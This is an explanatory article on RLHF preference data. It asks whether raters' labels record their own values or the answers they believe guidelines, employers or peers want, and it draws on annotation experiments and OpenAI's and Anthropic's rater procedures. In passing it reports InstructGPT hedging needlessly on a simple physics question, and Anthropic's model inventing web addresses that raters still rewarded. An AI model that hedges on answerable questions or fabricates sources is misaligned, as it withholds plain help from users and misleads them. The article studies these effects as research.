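# Annotators following perceived task norms instead of their own values in AI preference data

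## What a preference label is and what it is taken to show

Preference data are records of people's judgments about which of two or more outputs from an AI model is better. Companies that build chatbots get these judgments mostly from paid workers and train their models to produce more of what the workers chose. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and people who write about it often say it captures human preferences or human values.

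"Rater" here covers annotators, labelers, crowdworkers and others who do this work. A rater works for a requester, who sets the task and accepts or rejects the work. She reads instructions, wants to keep the job, and knows that someone may check her answers. Her recorded choice may therefore reflect her own view or a perceived task norm, meaning the answer she believes the task calls for, or the one she believes the requester or other raters consider right.

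### From a click to a trained model

RLHF took its modern form in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which trained programs to play video games and control simulated robots. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of each task, then compared pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, of a program attempting it. They marked one clip as preferred, called the two equally good, or said they couldn't compare them, in which case the researchers dropped the pair. A second program learned to predict these choices, and the first was trained to do whatever the second scored highly. So even in this early case, preferring a clip meant something close to judging that it did better at the described task.

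OpenAI applied the method to written answers in InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) started with prompts, the written requests that users type, most of them from OpenAI's customers. For each prompt the model produced between four and nine answers, and a rater ranked them. A ranking of four answers yields six pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine yields 36. These comparisons make up the preference dataset. Each entry usually holds a prompt, the answer the rater chose and the answer she rejected.

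Ouyang and colleagues next trained a reward model, a language model with its last layer replaced so that it reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. They trained it to give the chosen answer a higher number than the rejected one. In the reinforcement learning stage that followed, the chatbot wrote answers to about 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scored each answer, and training shifted the chatbot toward higher-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it began. No human rated answers in this stage. The raters' earlier choices influenced the finished chatbot through the reward model's predictions of what they would have chosen.

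According to *Preference Data*, Lambert's guide to how such data are produced, raters often compare two answers on a five- or eight-point scale, from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Engineers then reduce each rating to a choice of one answer, which discards how strongly the rater preferred it. The chosen answer may be incorrect or even bad, since the rater only had to judge it better than the alternative.

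Training recipes have become longer since 2022. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes models that go through many rounds of training, some of which reward answers a computer can check, such as the solution to a mathematics problem. Some methods skip the separate reward model and train the chatbot directly on the pairs. AI models also now supply part of the preference data, though laboratories do not disclose how much. Human choices matter most where answers cannot be checked mechanically, and whose judgment a label records is also most open to question in those cases.

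### The formula that turns choices into scores

Most reward models rest on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Give answer A a score s_A and answer B a score s_B. The probability that a judge chooses A over B is then

P(A over B) = exp(s_A) / (exp(s_A) + exp(s_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_A − s_B)))

The probability that the judge chooses A depends only on the gap between the two scores, so adding 10 to both doesn't change it. With a gap of 0, the judge is equally likely to choose either one. The probability of choosing A is about 73 percent when A's score is higher by 1, 88 percent when it is higher by 2, and 95 percent when it is higher by 3.

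Training uses the formula in reverse, to infer scores from choices. If raters choose A over B 73 times in 100, the score gap that best fits their choices is the natural logarithm of 73/27, or about 1. For each recorded pair, training computes a penalty, −ln P(chosen over rejected), and adjusts the reward model to make the total penalty small. If the model already scores the chosen answer 2 points above the rejected one, the penalty is 0.13. If it scores the chosen answer 2 points below, the penalty is 2.13 and the correction is larger.

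In the Bradley-Terry model, each item has a fixed hidden strength, and observed choices reflect those strengths with some noise. Applying the model to raters assumes that each choice reveals, with some error, what the rater prefers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) classifies this as a model of latent utility, meaning how much a person values an option, which the analyst can't observe directly and infers from the person's choices. The survey adds that when raters differ, fitting one score to all of them is also a decision about how to combine their preferences, even if nobody intended it.

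Two claims about preference labels are easy to confuse. The first is that some score predicts what raters choose, and the second is that this score measures what they prefer. The mathematics requires only the first, and the second is an added assumption. Christiano and colleagues treat the reward as a "latent factor explaining the human's judgments", and that factor could be taste, obedience or a guess about what the employer wants. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) lists a version of the second claim among the field's presumptions: that pairwise preferences can serve as a basis of human values. It also cites the economist Amartya Sen's old argument that choosing a thing and preferring it are different.

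The error term doesn't solve this problem, because it treats choices that go against the rater's preference as random noise. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10 percent chance that the rater answers at random, which keeps the predicted probability from ever exceeding 95 percent. Random errors like these make the scores less precise without biasing them. But a rater who always picks the answer she thinks her employer wants chooses consistently, so the reward model fits her choices as readily as it would fit her own preferences.

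Chess rating systems use the same kind of formula as models of preference labels, but a chess result has one meaning because both players know what counts as winning. *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that preference datasets mix requests from many domains, some harder to judge than others, and likens this to using one rating system for chess, Go and poker. Raters can also apply different standards to the same pair of responses.

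### One click, four questions

Suppose a user types, "Should the voting age be 16? Don't give me both sides. Tell me what you honestly think." Answer A says yes and gives two reasons. Answer B sets out the main arguments, doesn't take a side, and offers to go deeper into any of them. A rater sees both answers and has to choose one.

She may ask herself *which do I prefer?* Perhaps evasive chatbots annoy her, so she clicks A. Even this question has more than one reading. She might like A because it is livelier, or because she agrees with it. She might also enjoy A but think that a chatbot with millions of users should stay out of elections, in which case her considered preference is B.

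She may instead ask which response the guidelines favor, meaning the written instructions that tell raters how to judge. OpenAI, in a public account of how its reviewers rate ChatGPT's outputs, gave "avoid taking a position on controversial topics" as an example of its broader guidance. A rater who follows that instruction chooses B, whatever she thinks of evasive chatbots. Raters often have to interpret the guidelines. Fortune (2023) reported that OpenAI guidelines dated July 2022 had a section on "culture war" topics. They allowed ChatGPT to supply an argument for using more fossil fuels but not to argue in its own voice for genocide. The voting age falls somewhere between those cases, and the rater has to decide where.

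Or she may ask *which does the requester want?* Her answer is a guess about a person or company, and it can conflict with the written rules. Suppose the only relevant line in her guidelines tells her to reward answers that follow the user's explicit instructions. Read literally, that line favors A, because the user asked the chatbot to take a side. But she may reason that no large company wants its chatbot to endorse a change in election law, and click B.

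Finally, she may ask *which will most raters pick?* This is a sensible question when her pay or her place on the project depends on matching the others. She may like A, read the guidelines as favoring A, and not know what the company wants, yet still click B because she expects the other raters to pick it as the safer choice.

The four questions have only two possible answers, so a click on B can fit three of these readings at once. A rater may also weigh several of the questions together, and separating those motives takes a formal model. In each case, the dataset records that B was chosen and A was rejected.

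What a reward model learns depends heavily on whether raters choose by their own preferences or by their reading of the guidelines. For example, seven of ten raters might personally prefer a frank answer, A, while nine of the ten read the guidelines as favoring a reticent answer, B. If all ten choose by personal preference, the Bradley-Terry gap is ln(7/3), or 0.85, in favor of A. If all ten follow the guidelines, it is ln(9/1), or 2.20, in favor of B. Both datasets would be called "human preferences", but training against the first reward model makes a chatbot more willing to give opinions, and training against the second makes it less willing.

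In the InstructGPT data, 7.7 percent of the prompts used to train the reward model were tagged as requesting opinionated content, political or otherwise. Written instructions can give raters more than one question to answer. The instructions Ouyang and colleagues used for their final evaluations told raters to follow the user's intention, which concerns someone else's wishes, and to rank truthfulness and harmlessness above helpfulness in most tasks, which is a stated standard. For borderline cases, raters were to ask which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant. This last test concerns the rater's own preference, but only within an imagined service encounter.

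### How requesters fix and check a right answer

Some guidelines ask raters for their own judgment (descriptive labeling), while others tell them to apply one stated standard whether or not they agree with it (prescriptive labeling). In either case, the requester usually wants evidence that raters are doing the work properly.

A gold question is an item with an answer the requester fixed in advance, mixed in with the ordinary work. A rater who misses too many looks careless or confused. That is a reasonable inference for arithmetic problems. But if the requester makes the voting-age pair a gold question with B as the correct answer, a rater who sincerely prefers A is marked wrong, and she learns something about what the project rewards.

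Under majority vote, the requester keeps the label that most raters gave an item. A 6–4 vote for B and a 10–0 vote for B are both recorded as B.

Inter-annotator agreement measures how often raters give the same label. The plain percentage can mislead, because two people who both click B most of the time will often coincide by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for that. It takes the observed agreement p_o and the agreement p_e that would arise by chance if each rater kept her own overall rate of clicking A and B but scattered the clicks at random:

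κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Suppose that two raters judge the same 100 pairs, each pair with one frank answer and one that declines to take a side.

| | Rater 2 picks declining | Rater 2 picks frank | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 picks declining | 62 | 18 | 80 |
| Rater 1 picks frank | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The two raters agree on 62 + 12 = 74 of the 100 pairs, so p_o is 0.74. By chance alone, they would both pick the declining answer in 0.80 × 0.70 = 0.56 of the pairs and both pick the frank one in 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.06, so p_e is 0.62. Kappa is then (0.74 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62), or about 0.32. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance, so 74 percent agreement is rather weak here. If both raters had split their choices evenly, the same 74 percent would have given a kappa of 0.48. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two raters.

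Requesters commonly treat high agreement between raters as a sign of good data, which is reasonable for many tasks, but it doesn't show whether the raters were reporting their own preferences or applying the guidelines. Suppose two raters label 100 pairs, each with a frank response and a reticent one. Half the pairs are about politics, where the guidelines favor declining to give an opinion, and half are about which phone to buy, where they favor a frank recommendation. One rater prefers frankness on every topic and the other prefers reticence. If both choose by taste, they disagree on every pair and kappa is 0. If both apply the guidelines, they agree on every pair and kappa is 1, even though their own preferences are the same as before.

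When the four questions lead to different answers, it is unclear which answer enters the data. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick raised a narrower version of this question in 2023, asking whether professional crowdworkers "follow the instructions or their innate values". Lambert still lists it as an open question in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture for his course on RLHF. The stored pairs cannot settle it because they don't record the rater's reason. Knowing how the requester collected them would help, but according to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model had come with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

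## How instructions and question wording change what raters report

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) introduced the distinction between descriptive labeling, which asks raters for their own judgment, and prescriptive labeling, which asks them to apply a stated standard, in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (NLP is natural language processing, or computing with text). Their main case was hate speech, where people disagree about which posts deserve the label. They argued that anyone commissioning labels should choose one approach before collecting data, because each produces data with a different use.

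### Uses of descriptive and prescriptive labels

Descriptive labeling works like an opinion survey. If 12 of 20 raters call a post hateful, then 60 percent of these raters consider it hateful, and the other eight are not wrong. Researchers use such data to compare groups. For example, studies that Röttger and colleagues cite found that young adults and people who identify as LGBTQ+ were more likely than others to rate random social media comments as toxic. A company can also use the spread of answers to estimate how many of its users would object to a model's decision.

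Descriptive annotation also has the practical difficulties of a survey. The requester must decide whose beliefs the data should represent, then recruit enough of those people for every item. One study cited by Röttger and colleagues gathered labels from 641 raters, but on only 15 posts, and most datasets have a handful of raters per item. Disagreement is hard to interpret because the labels don't show whether a rater misread the post or sincerely dissents. Kappa therefore can't measure the quality of descriptive data, and at best shows how much opinion varies.

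Prescriptive labeling suits a company that wants a model to apply its content policy consistently. When raters disagree, either someone has misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines are unclear, and the company can correct both problems. Agreement among raters is therefore a useful, if imperfect, measure of quality. If the company publishes its guidelines, outsiders can also dispute the standard.

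No set of guidelines covers everything, though. A whistleblower shared 300 pages of Facebook's rules for moderators in 2021, and even extensive legal definitions of hate speech leave room for interpretation. Examples in the guidelines can also influence raters more than the requester intended. *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (Bhandari, 2023) cites a finding by Parmar and colleagues that crowdworkers pick up recurring patterns in instruction examples and repeat them in the data they produce.

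Prescriptive labels are weak evidence of what raters value, because the requester asked raters to set their own views aside. Descriptive labels are better evidence if the raters had a view and reported it.

Many datasets don't fit neatly into either approach. Röttger and colleagues graded 11 English-language datasets of hateful or abusive text, using what their creators had disclosed, and placed only five firmly at one end. One of the two they could not place gave raters 11 detailed criteria for hate speech, but one criterion was that the post uses a "problematic" hashtag, which each rater had to interpret. If three of five raters in such a dataset label a post hateful, the data don't show whether the other two hold a different opinion or misapplied the criteria. The requester should keep labels that reflect a different opinion and correct those that are errors.

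Preference datasets can have the same problem, because their instructions often contain rules even though the word "preference" suggests descriptive labeling. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), an open dataset of human choices between AI models' answers, asked raters of multilingual exchanges to penalize answers in the wrong language. It asked raters of programming answers to check whether the code had enough comments and followed established styles. A rater who picks the better-commented program may like comments or may be following the instructions. The training data kept only the three ratings of each pair that agreed most with one another. Dropping the outliers makes sense if they are errors, but if they are opinions, it removes some of what a survey would try to measure.

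### An experiment with three prompts

Röttger and colleagues ran an experiment to show how much instructions affect labels. They recruited 60 raters in the UK through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and randomly assigned them to three groups of 20. Every rater labeled the same 200 Twitter posts, in the same order, as hateful or not hateful.

| Group | Question | Further instruction | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
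|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | Disregard whether other people would find it hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive | "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Disregard your own feelings; detailed guidelines behind a link | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Control | "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | A one-sentence definition: abusive, and targeted at a protected group or its members | 72.5% | 0.15 |

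Average agreement is the share of rater pairs who gave a post the same label, averaged over all posts. If the 20 raters split 17 to 3 on every post, average agreement would be about 73 percent. In the descriptive group, chance alone would have produced about 67 percent agreement, so kappa is only 0.20.

Raters given detailed guidelines agreed more often, and the gap between the prescriptive group and the others is too large to attribute to chance. Because raters were randomly assigned, the groups should have held similar views on average, and the descriptive group's answers show that raters' personal views differed. Personal opinion alone is therefore very unlikely to explain the prescriptive group's 93.7 percent agreement. Some raters in that group almost certainly gave labels they would not have given if asked how they personally felt.

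The agreement figures give a rough minimum for how often this happened. On average, at least 2.9 of the 20 raters per post gave the less common label in the descriptive group, compared with at most 1.2 in the prescriptive group. The difference is at least 1.7 raters per post, or about 8 in every 100 labels. The true number could be several times higher, because a whole group can switch from one label to the other without changing the size of the minority.

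The size of the gap depends on the posts. Röttger and colleagues drew theirs from an older dataset in which three raters had labeled each post, and kept only those with a two-to-one split. Half had a majority for "hateful" and half for "not hateful". Guidelines can matter most on contested posts like these. They note that raters can reach very high agreement on clear-cut posts with hardly any instructions.

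The prescriptive and control prompts also differed in more than the length of the guidelines. Only the prescriptive group read that the researchers wanted objective judgments and that raters should disregard their feelings. The detailed criteria probably caused most of the difference between the groups, since raters can't learn where the boundary of hate speech lies from a request for objectivity. But the experiment can't separate the effect of the criteria from the effect of that request.

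Each rater saw only one prompt, so the study did not measure any rater's own view alongside their answer under the rule. The results therefore show that instructions changed the group's ratings, but not which raters changed theirs.

The control group is harder to interpret. Its agreement was as low as the descriptive group's, and the two groups did not differ systematically in which posts they disagreed on. Röttger and colleagues suggest that raters with little instruction tend to fall back on their own views. The results are also consistent with raters setting their feelings aside and guessing differently about what the researchers meant by "abusive" or which groups they counted as protected. Both explanations predict disagreement on the same posts, since a post that is borderline by people's own standards is probably also borderline under a vague definition.

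Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that when raters judge chatbot answers, one may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. Each can apply her reading consistently, so asking her the same question twice won't reveal the difference. To find it, the requester would have to interview raters about how they understand the criterion or compare answers statistically across groups.

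### Recording which rule each label rests on

Another way to find out how raters use guidelines is to have them name the rule they applied. In ordinary prescriptive labeling, a rater applies the guidelines and records only a class, such as "sexist". In *Let Guidelines Guide You*, Ruggeri, Misino and colleagues (2024) proposed guideline-centered annotation, in which the rater records the rule instead.

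In this method, the rater sees the list of rules but not the classes, and marks every rule that fits the item. The researchers then use a fixed table to convert the rules into classes. In the voting-age example, a rater would mark that answer B "avoids taking a position on a controversial topic", and the table would determine whether that counts for or against B. If the requester later changed its policy on opinions, it could change the table and keep the existing labels.

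Ruggeri and colleagues hid the classes because a rater who has to report both the class and the rule can choose the class first and then look for a rule that justifies it. They raise this objection to an earlier project on antisemitism by Jikeli and colleagues, which asked raters for both.

A small study compared this method with the ordinary one. Four raters worked in two pairs, and each pair labeled the same 200 sentences from English news articles as subjective or objective, in two batches of 100. One pair assigned classes directly, using 12 rules. The other pair marked which rules applied, using a version of the list that did not mention the classes. Agreement is given as Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure similar to kappa, where 100 is perfect.

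| | First batch | Second batch |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pair, agreement on class | 54.0 | 62.0 |
| Guideline-centered pair, agreement on class | 46.1 | 57.7 |
| Guideline-centered pair, agreement on rules | 28.9 | 38.9 |
| Average time per batch, ordinary pair | about 60 minutes | about 60 minutes |
| Average time per batch, guideline-centered pair | about 150 minutes | about 150 minutes |

The pairs agreed about equally well on classes, but the guideline-centered pair agreed much less often on which rules applied. Its two raters marked different rules in 115 cases, and in 66 of those the rules led to the same class. Ordinary labeling would have counted those 66 as agreement. So two raters who give the same prescriptive label may be applying different standards.

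As the study went on, the ordinary pair also reported relying more on their own criteria and less on the guidelines, which they consulted mainly for difficult sentences. Ruggeri and colleagues allow that these raters may have absorbed the rules during training, in which case their own criteria would match the written ones. The recorded classes don't show whether this happened. Researchers therefore can't safely assume that labels collected under detailed guidelines reflect either the guidelines or the raters' own opinions.

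With only two people per method, the differences between methods could be due to the people. A marked rule shows only that the rater could match a rule to the sentence. She may have reacted to the sentence first and then picked the rule closest to her reaction, even without seeing the classes. The method also doesn't record whether she thinks the rule is good.

Models trained on labels of this kind show a similar gap. Ruggeri and colleagues trained classifiers on two existing datasets that linked items to rules, one of unfair contract clauses and one of sexist comments. Classifiers that learned to match items to the text of the rules did about as well overall as those trained on classes alone. On the sexism data, the best such classifier classified 3,461 of 4,000 test comments correctly but picked the wrong rule for 423 of those.

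### Describing an item and judging a violation

Raters given the same criteria can answer differently depending on whether they are asked to describe an item or to judge it. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) tested this with photographs of clothing, meals and dogs, and with comments from online discussions. For each type of item they wrote a short code modeled on real ones: an office or school dress code, a school meal policy, an apartment building's pet rules and a forum's comment guidelines. Each code banned three features. For example, a dog broke the pet rules if it was large, badly groomed or aggressive-looking.

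One group of raters answered a factual question about each feature, such as whether the dog was large, and never saw the code. If a rater answered yes to any of the three questions, the researchers counted the item as a violation for that rater. A second group answered a normative question: they read the code, decided whether the item violated it, and then marked the features that justified their decision. Balagopalan and colleagues call the first condition "descriptive" because it asks about features, whereas Röttger and colleagues use the word for asking raters their own opinion. Each type had 2,000 items, and 20 raters labeled every item in each condition.

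Raters were less likely to find a violation when asked about the rule than when asked the factual question. In principle the two procedures should give the same answer, since a dog that has a banned feature breaks the rule. The share of raters whose answers implied a violation was 15 to 20 percentage points higher under the factual question for meals and dogs, and less than 8 points higher for clothing and comments. For 11 of the 12 features, raters who knew the rule were also less likely to say that the feature was present.

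The two conditions differed more often on contested items. They produced significantly different answers for 37.8 percent of all meals, and for 63.3 percent of the meals on which at least a fifth of raters in the factual condition had disagreed with the rest. For comments, the overall figure was 3.5 percent.

Balagopalan and colleagues ruled out several explanations for the difference between factual and normative answers. The normative group, who were asked about the rule, might have known more about the setting, so a third group answered the factual questions after learning, for instance, that the clothes were for an office or school. Their answers still differed from the normative group's. Asking whether an item complied with the code, instead of whether it violated it, made no significant difference, and neither did asking for the features before the verdict.

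In Zewe's MIT News report (2023), Balagopalan said the team had not explicitly tested why the gap occurs, but hypothesized that people think about rule violations differently and more leniently. The paper suggests that raters give close calls the benefit of the doubt because wrongly finding a violation may harm someone, while a factual error only misdescribes the world.

That leniency could come from the rater's own values, if she is reluctant to get people into trouble, or from a perceived task norm, if she believes that anyone applying a code should require clear evidence. The code did not call for leniency, and each rater saw only one version of the question for each type of item, so the experiment doesn't favor either explanation. It does show that a requester can change the labels without changing the stated criteria.

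The difference carried over to models. Balagopalan and colleagues trained classifiers on each set of labels and tested them on new items with normative labels. Those trained on factual labels were less accurate and more likely to predict violations that human raters hadn't found. Accuracy fell as much as it did when 50 to 95 percent of the data was removed or 20 to 40 percent of the training labels were corrupted. On the comments, switching a small language model from factual to normative labels improved accuracy by 5.5 percent, while keeping the factual labels and using a larger model improved it by 2.1 percent. Results on the comments varied a good deal between training runs.

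These comparisons treat the normative answers as correct, which favors models trained on normative answers. That is fair for a system meant to reproduce people's verdicts on rule violations. For a system meant to detect large dogs, the factual labels would be the right test, and the ranking might reverse. The practical problem arises when a company collects answers to one question and uses them to train a model meant to answer the other.

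### Changing the question while the goal stays fixed

In all these experiments, raters already had opinions that nobody had measured. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by teaching people what to value. Subjects first learned to play a simple delivery game on a grid, in which a vehicle loses 1 point for each move, gains 1 for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. The subjects then compared pairs of short clips of the vehicle's path, much as contractors did in the first RLHF experiments.

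A person who accepts this scoring can still compare clips by partial return, which is the total points earned during each clip, or by regret, which is how far each clip falls short of the best possible play. Suppose one vehicle spends three moves heading away from its destination and picks up two coins, scoring −1, while another spends three moves heading straight for the destination without reaching it, scoring −3. Partial return favors the first clip, but regret favors the second because the first vehicle must now spend three moves coming back.

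Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried three ways of pushing people toward judging clips by partial return or by regret, assigning subjects to conditions at random. In the first experiment, one group saw each clip's partial return, another saw its regret, and a third saw neither. Each group had about 40 people. Nobody told them to use the numbers, but their choices moved toward whichever number they saw. In the second, the researchers taught groups of ten to calculate and use one of the two quantities, and choices again moved toward the standard taught. In the third, they changed only the question, from "Which path do you prefer?" to one designed to encourage a particular standard. Choices also moved toward that standard, but the change was statistically significant only for some standards and some versions of the game.

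People who had been taught the same goal and looked at the same kind of clips reported different preferences depending on what the interface displayed or what they had learned to calculate. Question wording alone had the weakest and least consistent effect of the three. The researchers supplied the goal, though, and the game had exact scores. Raters comparing two answers about grief or politics have no such scores, so question wording may affect them more or less than it affected these subjects.

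Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues see this influence as useful. An algorithm that learns from comparisons assumes people make them in a certain way, and it can learn more accurately if raters do so. Their evidence is mixed, since teaching people to judge by regret led to reward functions that more often produced near-optimal play, while teaching partial return led to comparatively poor results. Still, if a requester cares mainly about how well the finished system performs, labels that follow a taught standard may serve better than spontaneous ones, even though they reveal less about the rater.

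### Wording effects in ratings of chatbot material

The standards in the delivery game apply to sequences of decisions, but most chatbot raters judge one answer at a time. Recent evidence on how wording affects judgments of chatbot material is less direct.

*HREF* (2024), a test of how well language models follow instructions, compared four prompts for AI models that stand in for human judges. One was written from the guidelines and examples that the human raters had used, and the other three changed the examples, dropped them or replaced the prompt entirely. The AI judges agreed with the human raters most when they worked from the humans' own guidelines. One explanation is that the human labels reflect those particular guidelines, so a judge without them can't fully reproduce the labels. But the matching prompt may also just have been a better prompt. Since the humans' instructions never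 changed, the comparison can't show how far those instructions shaped their choices.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked at whether people score a prompt differently when its wording changes. They used PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people scored the harmfulness of chatbot prompts from 0 to 100, and found three pairs of prompts that they judged to mean the same thing. In 16.7 percent of cases, the same person's two scores were more than 30 points apart. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to raise its power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. The paired prompts are close in meaning but not identical, so some of the smaller gaps may reflect real distinctions. In a small follow-up survey with minor changes of wording, which they say they did not design as a controlled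 experiment, about 13 percent of participants gave inconsistent scores to equivalent content.

Raters sometimes give identical items different scores. In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot conversations, one person scored the same exchange, "Hello" followed by a stock greeting, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which someone's scores for an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points. They judged that in 25 cases the content gave the person no real basis for a preference, and that in 14 the person had formed a view on the spot. One of the 14 was a neutral answer to whether Kanye West is a good role model, which the same person scored 87 and 54, perhaps because it can seem either balanced or evasive. The researchers assigned these categories from the content and the scores, without asking the raters.

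This instability complicates descriptive labeling because a rater asked what she personally feels may have no settled feeling to report. She may then form her opinion from the guidelines rather than set aside one she already held, and a change of wording may shift her answer in either direction. An experiment that asks the same person two versions of a question would also need to measure how much her answers vary when the question stays the same. Ghafouri and colleagues expect the problem to be worst for value-laden or ambiguous material, and accept that raters probably have stable preferences in many comparisons where one answer is clearly better.

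## How AI laboratories choose, train and check preference raters

A requester's standard can affect the labels through the wording of a question, and on a laboratory's project it usually does so in several other ways too. Before hiring a rater, the laboratory may give her a screening test and compare her answers with its researchers' answers. She then reads the guidelines and works through practice items that show how to apply them. Once the real work starts, she can ask about hard cases, sometimes in a chat room where other raters see the reply. Her ordinary tasks may include gold questions, which have answers set in advance. If she misses too many of them, or disagrees with other raters too often, she may be removed from the project.

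Choosing, training and checking raters can catch mistakes, but it can also filter out or change sincere opinions. A laboratory that wants its chatbot to stay out of politics may turn away applicants who like a frank answer to the voting-age question, and those it hires will learn from the guidelines that the reticent answer counts as better. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey of the method, lists two standard measures for screening raters. Agreement among raters shows whether they are consistent, and agreement with experts lets a laboratory keep only the people who match its experts. OpenAI and Anthropic both published accounts of their procedures in 2022, and they used these measures very differently.

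### OpenAI screened for agreement with its researchers

For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data-labeling company Scale AI. Ouyang and colleagues chose them using four criteria, two of which measured agreement with the researchers. Candidates flagged sensitive material, meaning anything likely to provoke strong negative feelings, including political content, in a set the researchers had already labeled. They also ranked several answers to the same prompt, and the researchers compared the rankings with their own. OpenAI aimed for at least 75 percent agreement on each test but treated the cutoff as flexible. For the other two criteria, candidates wrote answers to delicate prompts, which the researchers scored, and named the topics or cultural groups for which they felt able to recognize sensitive speech.

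OpenAI wanted contractors who would notice harmful content and be sensitive to the preferences of different groups. Comparing candidates' flags with the researchers' is a reasonable way to find people who can spot a slur, but rankings of overall quality also depend on taste. A candidate who reads carefully but likes shorter answers than the researchers do will get a lower agreement score than one who shares their taste, and the score alone can't distinguish that candidate from a careless one.

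After hiring the contractors, the researchers trained them, wrote detailed instructions for each task and answered questions in a shared chat room. All 19 contractors who responded to a survey agreed that the instructions made clear what to do. The researchers also revised the instructions as they worked out what they wanted to measure. Contractors put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness while labeling the training data, but put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. If a user asked for a fake product review, and one answer supplied it while the other declined, a contractor who followed her instructions would probably have favored the fake review in the training data and the refusal in the final evaluation, whatever she thought of fake reviews.

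OpenAI told raters to reward epistemic humility, meaning answers that admit uncertainty, and InstructGPT sometimes hedged on simple questions. For example, it answered that there was no way to predict accurately what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the instruction partly caused the hedging, but they did not test this.

The InstructGPT paper also discusses whose preferences the model learned. The researchers wrote that they had aligned it to a particular set of labelers, whose preferences depended on the instructions, on being paid for the work and on who gave the instructions. They said they had also aligned it to their own preferences, because they wrote the instructions and settled the edge cases, and implicitly to what OpenAI's customers found valuable enough to request. They did not claim that any of these groups was the right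 source of preferences.

OpenAI hired a second group of raters from the same vendors without the screening test and used none of their labels for training. These raters preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 about as often as the screened raters did. They agreed with one another 77.3 percent of the time, compared with 72.6 percent for the screened group, so the screening did not produce unusually uniform raters. This is limited evidence about how much the screening mattered, because many people with different tastes will prefer a model that follows instructions to one that often doesn't, and the second group may have worked from the same instructions as the first.

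### Anthropic let workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless"

Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, asked its workers for something closer to their own judgment. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) mostly let workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" themselves, because they wanted to test a training technique and not to define those words. Workers talked with a model about any topic they liked. At each turn they saw two replies, chose the more helpful and honest one, and continued the conversation from there. In a separate task, they tried to provoke harmful replies and chose the more harmful of the two.

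Bai and colleagues selected workers mainly by how sophisticated and varied their conversations were, not by agreement. They conjectured that people who wrote well would also judge replies well. They invited experienced US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and reviewed the roughly 20 who had produced about 80 percent of the data. They hired others through Upwork after similar light checks. This method doesn't test opinions directly, though it could favor people with a certain education. Among 28 of these "select" workers who described themselves in a survey, 20 had a college or graduate degree, a slightly higher share than the 74 of 115 in the general pool.

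The researchers still gave workers a page of detailed instructions, which said not to reward invented facts or irrelevant chatter and described the ideal assistant as polite, friendly and unwilling to condone illegal behavior. The page included sample replies with verdicts, such as "Never reward such behavior!" for a reply that quoted an exact flight price the model could not have known. The researchers also talked with the select workers daily on Slack, a workplace chat service, where they discussed hard cases and suggested things to try.

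A worker who enjoyed a confident, invented answer knew from Anthropic's instructions that she wasn't supposed to choose it. The Anthropic labels are therefore close to prescriptive on honesty, but closer to descriptive on matters the instructions left open, such as which of two sensible travel plans is more useful. The instructions didn't always work. They warned that the model often made up web addresses, yet Bai and colleagues found that workers often preferred replies containing addresses that didn't exist.

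### Two agreement rates that measure different things

OpenAI reported about 73 percent agreement and Anthropic about 63 percent. These figures come from different comparisons, so the gap doesn't show that OpenAI's raters were more careful or its instructions clearer.

| | OpenAI, 72.6% | Anthropic, about 63% |
|---|---|---|
| Who agreed with whom | One rater with another | A researcher with a worker |
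| How the laboratory chose the raters | Partly by agreement with its researchers | Mainly by the quality of their conversations |
| What they judged | Several answers, mostly to customers' prompts | Two replies in a conversation the worker had written |

The first row alone rules out a direct comparison. Suppose two workers each match the researchers on 63 percent of pairs. They agree with each other on every pair if they depart from the researchers on the same pairs, on about 53 percent (0.63 × 0.63 + 0.37 × 0.37) if their departures are unrelated, and on only 26 percent if their departures overlap as little as possible. Anthropic's workers could therefore have agreed with one another more often than OpenAI's contractors did, or much less often.

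OpenAI's nearest counterpart to Anthropic's figure is the 75 percent cutoff in its screening test, but raters had to meet that cutoff to get the job, so it is weak evidence of how they labeled afterward. The items also differed, since Anthropic's worker had written the messages and knew what she wanted from them, while the researcher had to guess. Bai and colleagues based Anthropic's figure on only about 320 comparisons, which they suspected were a poor sample.

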